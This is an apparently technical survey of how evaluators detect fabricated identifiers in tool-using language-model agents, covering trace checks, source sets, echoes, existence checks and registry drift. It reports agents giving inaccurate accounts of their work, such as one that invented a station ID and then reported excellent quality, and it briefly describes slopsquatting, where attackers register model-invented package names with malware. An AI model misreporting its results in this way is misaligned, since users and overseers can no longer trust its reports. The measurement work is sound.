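# Measuring Fabricated Identifiers in Tool-Using Language-Model Agents

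## What counts as a fabricated identifier in an agent's output?

A fabricated identifier is an order number, record key, web address or similar string that a language model writes without having any source for it. Fabricated identifiers matter most in *agents*, programs in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. For example, an agent might look up a customer, read the result, issue a refund and tell the customer what it did. Nearly every one of those steps depends on an identifier that the model has to reproduce exactly. Evaluators measure how often an agent fabricates identifiers by comparing each one it wrote with the material it had received by then. This comparison is easy to run but also easy to overinterpret, because an agent can write a correct identifier with no visible source or copy the wrong one from a good source.

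### Tool calls, tool responses and traces

A *tool* is software that the model can call by name, such as a search function, a booking system or a database query. The model writes a *tool call*, made up of the tool's name and its *arguments*, the values the tool should work on. A surrounding program runs the call and adds the result, the *tool response*, to the text that the model reads next. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives a minimal chain of two calls, `search_user(name='jane')` followed by `send_message(id=12345)`. The model can take the name from the user's request, but it has to take the ID from the first tool response because the user didn't provide it.

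*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a benchmark that sets agents to work on replicas of office services such as Slack and the file store Box, includes a run with a longer chain. The user, who supplied only names, wanted a new Box "hub", a shared collection, filled with the evaluation files from a folder. The agent asked Box to create the hub, and the response included the hub's number, 614230230203. A search for the folder returned its number, 1173971943. The agent listed that folder, found eight files, and sent a request to add them, with the hub's number in the address. It then used the hub's number again to check the contents.

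The *trace* of such a run is the complete, time-ordered record of user messages, tool calls, tool responses and the agent's own text. An *identifier* is a string that refers to one record or object in a system. A *mention* is one occurrence of an identifier in what the agent writes, either in a tool-call argument or in its answer. Those last two requests to Box contain two mentions of the same identifier.

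An identifier has to be exactly right, whereas a reader still understands a misspelled word such as "recieve". If a shop numbers its orders consecutively, changing one digit of an order number gives somebody else's order. Changing one character of a long random key almost certainly gives a key that matches no record. In *EVA-Bench*, a test for voice agents, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) point out that a confirmation code with one wrong character scores almost perfectly on word error rate, a common measure of transcription, but is useless to the caller. Random strings also seem to be hard for models to handle. Anthropic found that replacing them with meaningful names, or even with numbers counting up from zero, reduced hallucinations and made its model Claude more precise at retrieval.

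### Four cases

An agent can invent an identifier outright. In another run from *Agent-Diff*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash opened a direct message in a replica of Slack and received the channel's ID, DUPUX56JRI2. Two steps later it wrote D01L06A7W3N, which has the right format (eleven characters, starting with D) but belongs to no channel. The replica returned `channel_not_found`.

An agent can also use a real identifier in the wrong place. In an example from *From State to Action* (2026), a search for nearby attractions returned a museum with three identifiers: a map ID, a local place ID (museum_001) and an ID from Wikidata, a public database of facts (Q123456). The tool that fetches details needs the Wikidata ID. Two fine-tuned versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, picked the right museum and tool but passed museum_001 instead. Sometimes the identifier belongs to a different record. *From Evidence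 to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a refund that returns the number R42 and a later notification that has to quote it. Another refund's number would be wrong there, even if it were real.

Copying errors are a separate case. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) mentions an agent that tries to click '339' when the button's ID is 'a339', possibly because most other IDs on the page are bare numbers.

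Finally, an agent can write a correct identifier that has no visible source. When Pysklo and colleagues gave an agent the Box task without documentation, its first request was for folder 0. The prompt did not include this identifier, only the service's name, its web address and some general instructions. But 0 is the ID of Box's top-level folder, and the request worked. The model had presumably learned the convention in training.

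The *source set* is the part of the trace that counts as a legitimate origin for an identifier when the agent writes it, usually the user's messages and the tool responses so far. An identifier is *grounded* if it appears in the source set and *ungrounded* otherwise. These terms describe only whether the text appears there. Calling an identifier *fabricated* is a stronger claim about its origin, that the model produced the string with no source from which it could have copied or validly derived it. A *trace check* tests whether an identifier is grounded. It flags the Slack channel, the button and folder 0, and it passes museum_001. Flagging folder 0 is a *false alarm*. Passing museum_001 is a *miss*, which checking against a list of existing identifiers would not catch, because museum_001 exists.

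### Which of these are hallucinations?

Researchers have applied the word "hallucination" to invented identifiers, miscopied ones and even correct ones without a source. Identifiers attached to the wrong thing tend to get other labels. *From State to Action* treats museum_001 as an error in the identifier field, and Pysklo and colleagues classify the confusion of similar entities as a reasoning error. Pysklo and colleagues use "parameter hallucination" for invented IDs, names, timestamps and web addresses that neither the trace nor the user supplied. But neither of their totals for "parameter errors" and "hallucination" gives the number of invented identifiers. The first combines parameter hallucinations with wrong data types and misnamed fields. The second covers other things, such as false claims of success, even though the example they print for it is the invented Slack channel.

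Identifier errors are studied as part of agent hallucination. Zhang and colleagues classify hallucinated actions by whether they are unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history, or the agent's current observation of its environment. Identifier errors fall into more than one of these categories, since the miscopied button conflicts with the page in front of the agent and the invented Slack channel conflicts with a response from two steps earlier. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies hallucinations by stage. *Tool selection* hallucination means calling an unsuitable or non-existent tool, or calling one at the wrong time. *Tool usage* hallucination means giving the tool malformed or made-up arguments, which include invented identifiers. The two schemes classify folder 0 differently. Zhang and colleagues count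 only wrong actions as hallucinations, which excludes a request that was right. Xu and colleagues use a *model judge*, a language model that decides whether a value has support, and count any argument without a clear basis in the user's query as a hallucination, even if it is right. Read literally, their rule also counts the hub number 614230230203 as a hallucination, although the agent copied it correctly from a tool response.

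### In the call and in the answer

An identifier in a tool-call argument determines which record the software reads or changes. If the identifier is bad, the best outcome is an error message like Slack's, because the agent can then look up the right value and try again. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a case with no such error, involving an agent that analyses factory data. A user asked for trends in non-conformances (recorded departures from specification) at the bonding station. The agent wrote a plausible station identifier that did not exist, and the query returned zero rows. The agent took the empty result to mean that nothing had failed and reported that quality at the station was excellent. An evaluator who read only that answer would see a false statement about the factory but no bad identifier. The outcome is worse when a bad identifier happens to match another record,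 because the software then acts on the wrong customer or charge and reports success.

No software checks an identifier in the final answer before it reaches the user. A customer might write down a wrong booking code and discover the mistake only at the airport. Tests that check only the agent's changes to the database cannot catch this. Bogavelli and colleagues score task completion by comparing the final state of the database with the expected one, but they note that an agent can pass while misreading a confirmation code aloud, so they score spoken codes separately. A count of fabricated identifiers has to cover both tool-call arguments and the final answer. It helps to report the two separately, because a bad argument may cause only one retry, while a bad code in the answer reaches the customer.

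### Captions and summaries

The idea of counting things a model mentions that its source does not contain is older than agents. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, applied it to programs that describe pictures. Their measure, CHAIR, comes in two versions:

- CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

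One program described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench in the picture. One of the three objects it mentioned was hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 0.33, and the caption's only sentence contains that object, so CHAIRs is 1. CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones, scored this caption higher (0.87) than a correct one without the bench (0.54). On the usual split of the data, the tested systems mentioned an object that was not in the picture in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions.

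To make the count mechanical, Rohrbach and colleagues restricted it to 80 kinds of object and used a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. They determined what each picture contained from object labels and captions written by people, but both were incomplete. The labels included "dining table" but no coffee tables or side tables, which people also call tables, and the captions left out many objects that were plainly there. Using either the labels or the captions alone made the hallucination rate too high, because objects that were in the picture but missing from the record were counted as hallucinations. Every later version of the method can make the same error if its record of the source is incomplete.

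Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, moved the count from pictures to text. They took the named entities in a summary (people, places, organisations) and calculated what share of them also occurs in the source document:

precision-source = N(h ∩ s) ÷ N(h)

Here N(h) is the number of named entities in the generated summary, and N(h ∩ s) is the number of those that have a match in the source. A summary that compared coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with those in the UK, when the article never mentioned the UK, scores two out of three. The matching was deliberately loose. It ignored capitals and accepted part of a name, so that "Obama" matches "Barack Obama", and it left out dates and numerals because people write them in too many ways. These rules are sensible for names but nearly the opposite of what identifiers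 need, because identifiers often consist only of numerals, and accepting partial matches would let '339' match 'a339'.

Nan and colleagues also ran the measure on the reference summaries in their datasets, which journalists had written. In one dataset, XSUM, only about 79% of the named entities had a match in the source. This is because the XSUM "summary" is often the article's first sentence and the "source" is the rest of the article, which need not repeat the names. About a fifth of the entities were therefore ungrounded, but there is no reason to think the journalists invented them. This is the same problem as in folder 0, across a whole dataset. A share of ungrounded strings therefore can't be assumed to be a share of fabrications.

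### When the source is a growing trace

Unlike a picture or an article, which is finished before the model starts writing, a trace grows while the agent works. This changes the count of fabricated identifiers in several ways.

A tool response can ground only what the agent writes after it. If an agent quotes a refund number and the refund tool happens to return that number in the next step, the earlier mention was still ungrounded. Lin and colleagues apply this rule to actions in SafeActBench, their set of 656 test cases. An agent fails a test if it acts before the evidence for the action is in place, even if the action turns out to be correct.

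The trace also contains the agent's own writing. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the invented Slack ID in its reasoning and then used it in a call. If the agent's earlier text counted as a source, any invented identifier would count as grounded once the agent repeated it. The source set is therefore smaller than the trace, and whoever runs the check decides exactly which parts to include.

The agent also partly creates its own source, whereas every captioning program in a CHAIR test sees the same picture. Two agents with the same task may make different calls and receive different identifiers, and some identifiers, like the hub's number, do not exist until the agent asks for the thing they name. An agent that skips the lookup has little to copy from, so its rate of ungrounded identifiers reflects poor investigation as much as poor copying. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by freezing a run just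 before the risky decision and giving every model the same context, which in effect makes the trace a fixed document. This method shows what a model does next, but not how it would have reached that point.

Finally, a long trace contains many real identifiers, and most of them are wrong for any given argument. Nan and colleagues distinguished between entities missing from the source and real entities placed in a false relation. They left false relations for later work because these were much harder to check. Lin and colleagues check relations by tying each piece of evidence to the record it describes, so an amount read from charge C1 does not establish the amount of charge C2, even if the two are equal. This requires a specification, written in advance for each case, of what the agent must find out and about which record. Ordinary logs don't include such a specification, so a plain trace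 check can establish only that the string was there for the agent to copy.

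## How is an identifier traced back to a tool response?

*AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026), a framework for testing agents from Java code, includes a very short trace check. It extracts every string made of capital letters, a hyphen and digits from the agent's final answer. It then joins all the tool results into one lower-case text and searches it for each string. If any string is missing, the test fails with the code FABRICATED_ID. Only one of Gupta's 55 synthetic test cases contained an invented identifier, and the check caught it.

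This check ignores tool-call arguments and user messages, and accepts a string found anywhere in the results, including in an error message. A fuller procedure needs a complete log, a better way to find identifiers, and explicit rules for what counts as a source.

### The procedure

Tracing starts during the run, when the program that executes the tools saves what they return. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) recommends logging the calls that ran and their results, and checking answers against that log. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a system for testing whether agents follow set procedures, stores each step as a tool name, arguments, result and position in the sequence.

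The log should store a tool call's arguments separately from its result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, treats a call and its output as two objects, whereas a flat log puts both in one record. Searching that record for an identifier can turn up the agent's own argument, which may then be wrongly counted as something the tool returned. The log should also record when each response reached the model, because if an agent issues two calls at once, neither can use the other's result.

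The log should store tool responses in full. Agent software often shortens old ones to save space. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in OpenAI's software kit for agents that trims outputs longer than 500 characters once they are more than two turns old. In one of the paper's examples, a search for rental cars returned 8,560 characters, and the vehicle ID that the agent needed began at character 2,946. A log that kept only the first 1,000 characters would make a correct ID look ungrounded. An invented ID can also look grounded if the software shortens a response before the model reads it, because the full version contains identifiers that the model could not have copied. The log should therefore also record where the software cut the response.

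Missing calls cause the same problem. Lin and colleagues print an excerpt from a run in which an agent had to submit a bibliography. The task context gave the bibliography's identifier as cites_filtered_v3, but the agent submitted cset_filtered_61, which looks like a blend of the correct identifier and another one in the same response, rev_cutoff_61. The agent probably made up the identifier it submitted, but the excerpt omits three of the five information calls, and one of those might have returned it.

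Once the log is complete, the program extracts the identifiers. This is easy for typed arguments. If a tool's *schema*, the machine-readable description of its arguments, has a field called `order_id`, the whole value of that field is the identifier. In free text, such as the final answer or the body of an email, the program uses patterns. Gupta's pattern finds I-5583 but not W1042 or the Slack channel DUPUX56JRI2, which have no hyphen. A looser pattern that accepts any mixture of letters and digits also matches product names and paper sizes. Writing one pattern for each kind of identifier in the system usually works better. Searching the answer only for identifiers that the tools returned would find only grounded mentions, so the number of ungrounded ones would always be zero.

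Next, the program *normalises* the strings, rewriting each one in a standard form so that harmless differences don't prevent a match. "#w1042", "W1042." and "order W1042" should all become W1042. The program has to normalise the tool responses in the same way. Normalisation must preserve anything that distinguishes one record from another. Removing every letter prefix would turn item I-5583 and order W5583 into the same number, and it would hide copying errors such as "339" for "a339". Normalisation must also preserve case in systems that treat "aB3" and "AB3" as different keys.

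The program then reads the log in order, building up the source set as it goes, so it compares each mention only with what came before. It should match the whole identifier. Gupta's test accepts any substring, so an invented I-558 would pass if the source set contained I-5583. Ma and colleagues avoid this for numbers by rejecting any match that touches another digit. The program should also search field names as well as values, since some systems return a list of items with each item's ID as the field name.

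The last step is to label each mention with its origin. The program in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) first checks for an exact match in the user's input or a trusted constant, then in a field of an earlier tool output, and then for a reliable transformation of a known value. If the origin is still ambiguous and the argument confers authority, the program assigns a low-trust label. A good label also includes the tool, the field and the position in the log, so an evaluator can change the rules about sources and recount without running the agent again.

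In pseudocode:

```
sources     = identifiers in the system prompt and tool schemas, with origins
agent_first = empty set

for each event, in the order the model read or wrote it:
    for each id in identifiers(event):           # extract, then normalise

        if event is a user message or a tool response:
            if id is in agent_first and event is not a record of id:
                skip                             # only an echo
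            else:
                add this occurrence to sources[id]

        if event is a tool call or an answer:
            if id is in sources:              label mention with sources[id]
            else if the agent may create it:  label mention "created"
            else:                             label mention "ungrounded"
            if id is not in sources:          add id to agent_first
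```

The set `agent_first` holds identifiers that the agent wrote before any source contained them. A "record of id" is a tool response that returns the identified object or confirms that the agent has just created it.

### Which text counts as a source?

Researchers disagree about which sources an identifier may come from, partly because their checks have different purposes. Gupta accepts only tool outputs, as do Elkoussy and Perez. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) also accepts the user's request. *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-calling agents, uses a model judge to look for hallucinated arguments and gives the judge almost everything, including the agent's own earlier actions. Ma and colleagues also search the agent's earlier calls, but to classify how argument values arise rather than to catch invented ones.

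| Work | User messages | Tool responses | Operator's text | Agent's earlier actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | no | yes | no | no |
| Elkoussy and Perez | no | yes | no | no |
| *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* | yes | yes | no | no |
| *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* | yes | yes | trusted constants | no |
| Ma and colleagues | yes | yes | defaults in tool schemas | yes |
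| *CAST* | yes | yes | policies and tool descriptions | yes |

User messages should count as sources for identifiers. If a customer asks about order W1042 and the agent repeats that string, the agent hasn't invented it. Excluding user messages makes sense only for the narrower question of whether the agent looked something up. The label should still show which mentions came from the user, because in many benchmarks a second model plays the user and can invent identifiers itself.

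The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the agent, should count as a source for the same reason. It may include the number of the shop's returns desk or the ID of the account that the agent works for. A default value in a tool schema is also a source, because the operator put it there for the agent to use. But a schema may also illustrate a format with a placeholder such as W0000000, which doesn't refer to any order. If an agent sends that placeholder as an order number, a check that treats the whole schema as a source will pass it. The simplest solution is to include defaults and lists of permitted values, and leave out examples.

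#### The agent's own text

The agent's earlier text must not count as a source, as the invented Slack channel showed. This exclusion affects many mentions. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues examined 167 correct argument values whose source had dropped out of the text they showed to a judge. They found the source in a tool response for 80 of the values, in an earlier call by the agent for 82 and in other text by the agent for 5. Accepting the agent's calls as sources did no harm there because all the values were correct. In a search for inventions, it would let through every invented argument that the agent used more than once.

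In long runs, agent software often replaces old messages with a model-written summary. Because the summary is model output, any identifier in it still has to be traced to the original tool response, which is another reason to store those responses in full.

#### Echoes

An error message often repeats the argument that caused it. If an agent asks for order W1024 and the tool returns "Order W1024 not found", the string appears in a tool response, and a simple search will treat it as grounded. But it appears there only because the agent sent it, and the message is evidence that the order doesn't exist.

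*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) addresses a more general version of this problem in its defence against attackers who tamper with an agent's arguments. Its system, AuthorityFlow, reconstructs the chain of facts behind each argument and keeps the exact passage each fact came from, so a string's presence in the context is not enough to justify an argument. This requires a good deal of interpretation, whereas for identifiers it is enough to check who wrote the string first.

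The error message "Order W1024 not found. Did you mean W1042?" echoes W1024 but also supplies W1042, which may be new, so discarding all error messages could lose useful identifiers. Echoes also occur outside error messages. A search tool may return an empty list together with the query, the agent may reread notes it wrote to a file earlier, and a customer may ask "What is RL-88213?" after reading that number in the agent's previous message. The pseudocode applies the same rule to all of these cases. If the agent wrote the identifier first, a later appearance doesn't count unless a tool returns the record itself.

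That exception covers lucky guesses, such as folder 0 in Box. After Box returned the folder, later mentions of it had a legitimate source, but the first mention remains ungrounded.

#### Identifiers that the agent may create

Some identifiers are supposed to be new, such as the name an agent gives a folder it creates or the names a programming agent picks for files and branches. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* likewise distinguishes an email tool's recipient, which usually needs a source, from its body, which the agent may compose.

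The evaluator therefore needs a list, written before the run, of which arguments in each tool may hold new values. `create_folder(name=...)` accepts a new name, whereas `delete_folder(name=...)` needs an existing one. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* makes this point about arguments called "path" and "id", whose roles differ between tools. The evaluator labels a mention in a listed argument "created" and adds the name to the source set once the tool confirms the creation. An agent that may create an object may not be allowed to choose its identifier. For example, an agent may be allowed to request a refund, but the payment system assigns the refund number.

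### A worked example

Suppose a customer wants to return some items from order W1042. The system prompt and the tool schemas contain no identifiers. The agent passes W1042 to a tool that lists the order's items, and the tool returns I-5583 and I-2207. The agent then passes W1042 to a second tool, which lists items that shipped later, and this tool returns I-5584. Neither response includes the order number. Next, the agent tries to look up the order but swaps two digits and sends W1024, and the lookup tool returns "Order W1024 not found".

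The agent tells the customer that items I-5583 and I-5584 from order W1042 can be returned and that it could not find order W1024. It also gives RL-88213 as the return label number, although it never called a tool that issues labels.

| Identifier in the answer | Earlier appearances | Search of the whole transcript | Search without own text and echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1042 | user's message, agent's calls | passes | passes (user) |
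| I-5583 | first tool's response | passes | passes (tool) |
| I-5584 | second tool's response | passes | passes (tool) |
| W1024 | agent's call, error message | passes | flagged |
| RL-88213 | none | flagged | flagged |

A search of everything before the answer flags 1 of 5 identifiers (20%). If the search included the answer itself, it would flag none. Excluding the agent's own text doesn't change the result, because the error message still contains W1024. Excluding that echo as well raises the count to 2 of 5 (40%).

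The evaluator may then decide to exclude W1042 from the count, since copying an order number from the customer's message is little evidence of how well the agent handles tool responses. That leaves 2 of 4, or 50%. The agent did the same thing in all three cases, so a published rate means little without the rules used to calculate it.

Two checks can produce the same rate by flagging different identifiers. Suppose an evaluator widens Gupta's pattern to include order numbers but still accepts only tool results, including error messages, as sources. The check now flags W1042, which the customer supplied, and passes W1024, which the agent got wrong. It still flags RL-88213, so the total is again 2 of 5. Anyone testing a new check should read the flagged strings as well as the rate.

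Mentions in tool calls should be counted separately. The calls mention W1042 twice and W1024 once, and the procedure flags 1 of the 3 mentions, W1024. It searches only the text before each call, because a check that ignored time order would find W1024 in the error message that the call caused and accept it.

The labels also help with diagnosis. W1024 is almost certainly a copying error, because it closely resembles W1042. RL-88213 resembles nothing in the log and appears to be invented. Both get the same result from the trace check, but someone looking for the cause would treat them differently.

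### Recording the source during the run

These methods reconstruct an identifier's origin after the fact, and Gupta notes that a matching string may have referred to something else. An alternative is to record each value's source when the agent uses it. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the software around the agent records automatically, links that a model or a person infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares itself. They consider the agent's declarations the weakest because a citation may not support the sentence it is attached to.

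#### SAP: an origin for every argument

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAP*, record origins while generating artificial conversations for training agents. One model plans a conversation and assigns each tool argument a type of origin. A second model fills in the actual values, and a program runs each call straight away. A third model writes the user's messages last, so that they fit the calls. There are five types:

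- `initial_state`: a value from the starting data of the simulated system. It reaches the agent through the user's message or a read-only call in the same turn.
- `prev_output`: a field in the result of an earlier call. The record gives the turn, the call and the field.
- `prev_user_msg`: a value from an earlier user message.
- `self_create`: a new value that the user introduces in the current turn. Despite the name, it is not something that the agent makes up.
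- `fallback`: a substitute for a planned source that turned out to be unusable. The record keeps the original plan.

SAP accepts a value only if its origin is declared, and an origin that is an earlier output or message must exist or already be scheduled. In an example from Tian and colleagues, an agent has to copy a file called routes.js. With the full method, the second model takes the name from an earlier directory listing. Without the step that validates each turn, it writes route.js, and both the copy and a later attempt to read the file fail.

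Recording origins also changed the conversations. When Tian and colleagues removed the tags but kept the plan, 92% of the conversations ran successfully, compared with 89% with the tags, but none of the arguments came from an earlier tool output. A small model trained on data without the tags averaged 24.0% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a standard test of tool calling, while one trained on the full data averaged 30.4%.

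Across four models, between 2.0% and 4.8% of arguments in SAP needed a fallback. This rate measures how often the planned source didn't work out, not how often a value was fabricated, and the substitute was often a real value from the starting data. Tian and colleagues also say that DeepSeek-V4-Flash tends to "fabricate literals", because 59% of its arguments were new user-side values or came from user messages, and only 9% came from earlier outputs. That 59% isn't a fabrication rate either, because the third model then writes the new values into the user's messages, which gives them a source in the finished conversation. SAP can do this only because it controls both sides of the conversation, whereas a deployed agent can't change what its customer said. SAP also labels only tool-call arguments, not the final answer.

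#### TRACER: a quotation for every sentence

*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about images using tools such as text recognition and web search. The model writes each sentence of its answer together with a record of where the sentence came from. In the record, it names a tool call, such as OCR_2, quotes a passage from the tool's output, and states whether the sentence repeats the passage, condenses it or draws an inference from it. The instructions for generating the training data require the quotation to be an exact substring of the tool's output.

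This requirement is useful for identifiers because a program can check it with a plain string search. In the worked example, the sentence about I-5584 could quote the second tool's response. No response contains RL-88213, so the agent would have to leave the label out, quote something irrelevant or make up a quotation, which the search would detect.

Two additions would make TRACER suitable for identifiers. The quotation should contain the identifier itself, since TRACER allows a sentence to draw an inference from a passage that doesn't include it. The rule about echoes is also still necessary, because "Order W1024 not found" is an exact substring of a tool response and would pass.

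Models don't produce these records reliably without training and checking. Yu and colleagues gave a model the correct answers and had it write records for 23,655 existing runs, then kept 14,183 after filtering out wrong answers, malformed records and poor citations. They trained a model on these examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, accepted every record in 77.5% of that model's test answers. That share rose to 93.6% after another round of training in which an answer with any faulty record received no reward.

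A correct record still doesn't prove that the model used the passage it quoted. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the records as an account of external support, not of the model's internal computation. An agent could remember a fact from training, then find a matching passage and cite it. They recommend keeping the original tool outputs for audit even when every sentence has a citation. With those outputs, an evaluator can run an ordinary trace check on the same answer and see whether it agrees with the agent's citations.

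## What does a check against a knowledge source add?

A trace check flags the return label number RL-88213 because no tool or user supplied it, but it can't show whether the label exists. Finding that out requires an *existence check*, which looks the identifier up in a *knowledge source*, an authoritative list such as the shop's database, a product catalogue or a registry of software packages. Either check can pass an identifier that the other flags, so running both sorts identifiers into four groups.

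| | In the knowledge source | Not in the knowledge source |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | Copied from a tool or the user, though possibly from the wrong record | Copied from stale or faulty tool data, or from a user who was mistaken |
| **Ungrounded** | Remembered correctly, or a lucky guess | Invented or miscopied, or valid but missing from an incomplete list |

An identifier that passes both checks can still be wrong. The museum's local ID passed both, but the tool needed a different ID. A medical code can also exist but refer to the wrong disease.

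A grounded identifier that doesn't exist usually points to a problem outside the model. For example, a search index may still list an order that the shop has deleted, and the agent copies its number. The user can also be the source of the error. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of code hallucinations, includes a request for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a package that does not exist on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Sixteen of 17 models responded as if the package existed. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example and a set of configuration options. The model invented the options, but the package name came from the user, so a trace check passes the name while an existence check flags it.

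Ungrounded identifiers that exist are harder to interpret. The agent presumably remembered folder 0 from training, but an agent that makes up an order number can also match a real order. Only the made-up number is a fabrication, and neither check can distinguish it from a remembered identifier. If the log and the list are complete and there are no copying errors, the number of fabricated identifiers is therefore between the count in the bottom-right cell and the total for the bottom row.

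### How many inventions pass by chance?

If the shop had issued an order W1024, the agent's miscopied number would have passed an existence check. How often this happens depends on how crowded the numbering is. Let f be the share of an agent's identifiers that it invents, and d the share of well-formed strings that are in use. Assume that the inventions are random well-formed strings and that the list contains every valid identifier. Among N identifiers there are fN inventions. A fraction d of these match a real record by chance, so the check flags the remaining fN(1 − d):

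measured rate = f(1 − d)

A shop that has issued 60,000 of the 100,000 possible five-digit order numbers has d = 0.6. Suppose an agent invents 10% of the order numbers it writes. Out of 1,000 numbers, 100 are invented, and about 60 of those match real orders. The check flags only the other 40, so the measured rate is 4% when the true rate is 10%. The 60 it misses are the dangerous ones, because the shop's software would have rejected the other 40 anyway.

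The problem almost disappears with long random keys. If each of the ten characters after the D in a Slack channel ID can be any capital letter or digit, there are about 3.7 quadrillion possible IDs. In a workspace with a million channels, a randomly invented ID would match a real one about once in 3.7 billion attempts.

An evaluator who knows d can divide the measured rate by 1 − d to recover f, but the result is unreliable when most numbers are in use. At d = 0.95, the same 100 inventions would produce about five flags. If chance made that three or seven, the estimate would change from 10% to 6% or 14%. A trace check avoids this problem because it compares each identifier with the few in the trace rather than with every number the shop has issued.

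### Models do not guess at random

The formula treats each invented identifier as a random draw, but models produce some strings more often than others. A better version replaces d with g, the probability that one of the model's own guesses exists, so the measured rate is f(1 − g). Suppose the shop issued its 60,000 numbers in order, from 00001 to 60000. If an agent invents order numbers by changing the last digit of one it has just seen, nearly all of them will belong to real orders, and its measured rate will be close to zero. If it uses 99999 whenever it invents a number, none will belong to a real order, and its measured rate will be the full 10%.

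The best evidence on how models guess comes from software packages, which programmers install by name from public registries. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and looked for package names that did not exist. They then repeated 500 prompts that had led to an invented name, ten times each. The same invented name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and not once for 39%, whereas random guesses would almost never repeat.

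Of the invented Python package names, 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages, so a check against a combined list of Python and JavaScript packages would have passed them. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) found that between 5% and 11% of fabricated names were words from the user's prompt. A trace check could also wrongly accept such a name, because the string appears in the user's message even though the user never offered it as a package. Spracklen and colleagues found that 48.6% of the invented Python names were at least six single-character edits away from the closest real name, so many were not near-copies.

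Therefore, g can be much larger than d. Short, sensible names often belong to real packages, even though almost no random string of letters does. Repetition also makes the estimate less stable. If a model keeps producing the same string, the measured rate depends heavily on whether that string exists.

For a private database, an evaluator can estimate g by running both checks. The model can't have memorised the shop's order numbers, so if the trace check flags 100 inventions and 90 of them turn out to exist, g is about 0.9. This method fails for package names because a model that writes a real package name without a source has probably memorised it.

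### A registry can change after the fact

To decide which names were invented, Spracklen and colleagues compared them with lists of all the packages in the two registries on 10 January 2024. Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 440,445 (19.7%) were not on the lists. The average share was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

Anyone can register an unused package name. An attacker can ask a model for code, note a package name it invents, and publish malware under that name for the next user to install. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*. Once the invented name is registered, it passes an existence check, so Spracklen and colleagues warn in a later article, *Package Hallucinations* (2025), that checking names against a live registry gives only an "illusion of verification". They also describe their own rates as lower bounds, because attackers may already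 have registered some invented names before January 2024. An old list can also cause real packages to be counted as invented, because it lacks any package published between the list's date and the test.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured both effects. He gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and looked up the names in the live registries in November. A name counted as invented if its package didn't exist when the model wrote it. Of 2,282 such names, 25 had been registered by November, at least one of them with malware. A plain lookup in November would have counted all 25 as real. Earlier versions of the paper relied on old lists and wrongly counted as invented 161 names whose packages already existed when the models wrote them.

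*Importing Phantoms* (2025) used a similar remedy, collecting packages' release dates to reconstruct what a registry contained on a given day. Evaluators of agents need the same precaution, because an order number that an agent invents today may belong to a real customer next week, and a valid one may disappear when the shop deletes the order. The simplest solution is to do the existence check during the agent's run, or soon after it, and log the result.

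Mismatched names caused more of the error in Churilov's earlier counts than dates did. Python code often refers to a package by a different name from the one in the registry; programmers install PyYAML, for example, but write `import yaml`. Churilov had counted many such names as inventions, and correcting this removed between 144 and 207 mentions per model. With all corrections, the rates of invented names fell by about a fifth, to between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions.

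Churilov concludes that the newer models are about level with the commercial models of 2024. The comparison is rough because the two studies collected package names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model which packages its code or the task required.

### When the list is wrong

An incomplete list produces false alarms, which can outnumber the invented identifiers that the check catches. In the shop example, the check correctly flags 4% of mentions as invented. If the list also lacks 5% of the valid order numbers, the check will flag another 4.5% of mentions (5% of the 90% that are valid). The measured rate of 8.5% looks close to the true rate of 10%, but more than half of the flagged numbers are valid.

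Python's standard library modules come with the language, so the package registry does not list them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that counting these modules as fabrications raised the average rate for eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%. The error ranged from 2.8 to 9.4 percentage points depending on how the models generated their answers, so it also distorted comparisons between methods. Churilov found no such inflation in his data, which shows that the size of the error depends on how a study extracts names.

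Even a list that experts maintain can disagree with the data it describes. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) checked agents' database queries against *ontologies*, formal descriptions of the kinds of things in a database and how they relate. One check rejects any query that uses a property the ontology doesn't declare. In their illustration, it rejects a correct query for the population of Dublin because the data contain populations but the ontology doesn't declare a population property.

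For Uniprot, a database of proteins, the curators' own ontology flagged more correct answers than one derived automatically from the data. On real agent answers, the flags from the curators' ontology were only marginally more precise than random ones. These results cover a whole set of checks, not just lookups. Before relying on any such check, including a lookup, an evaluator should run it on identifiers known to be valid and see how many it rejects.

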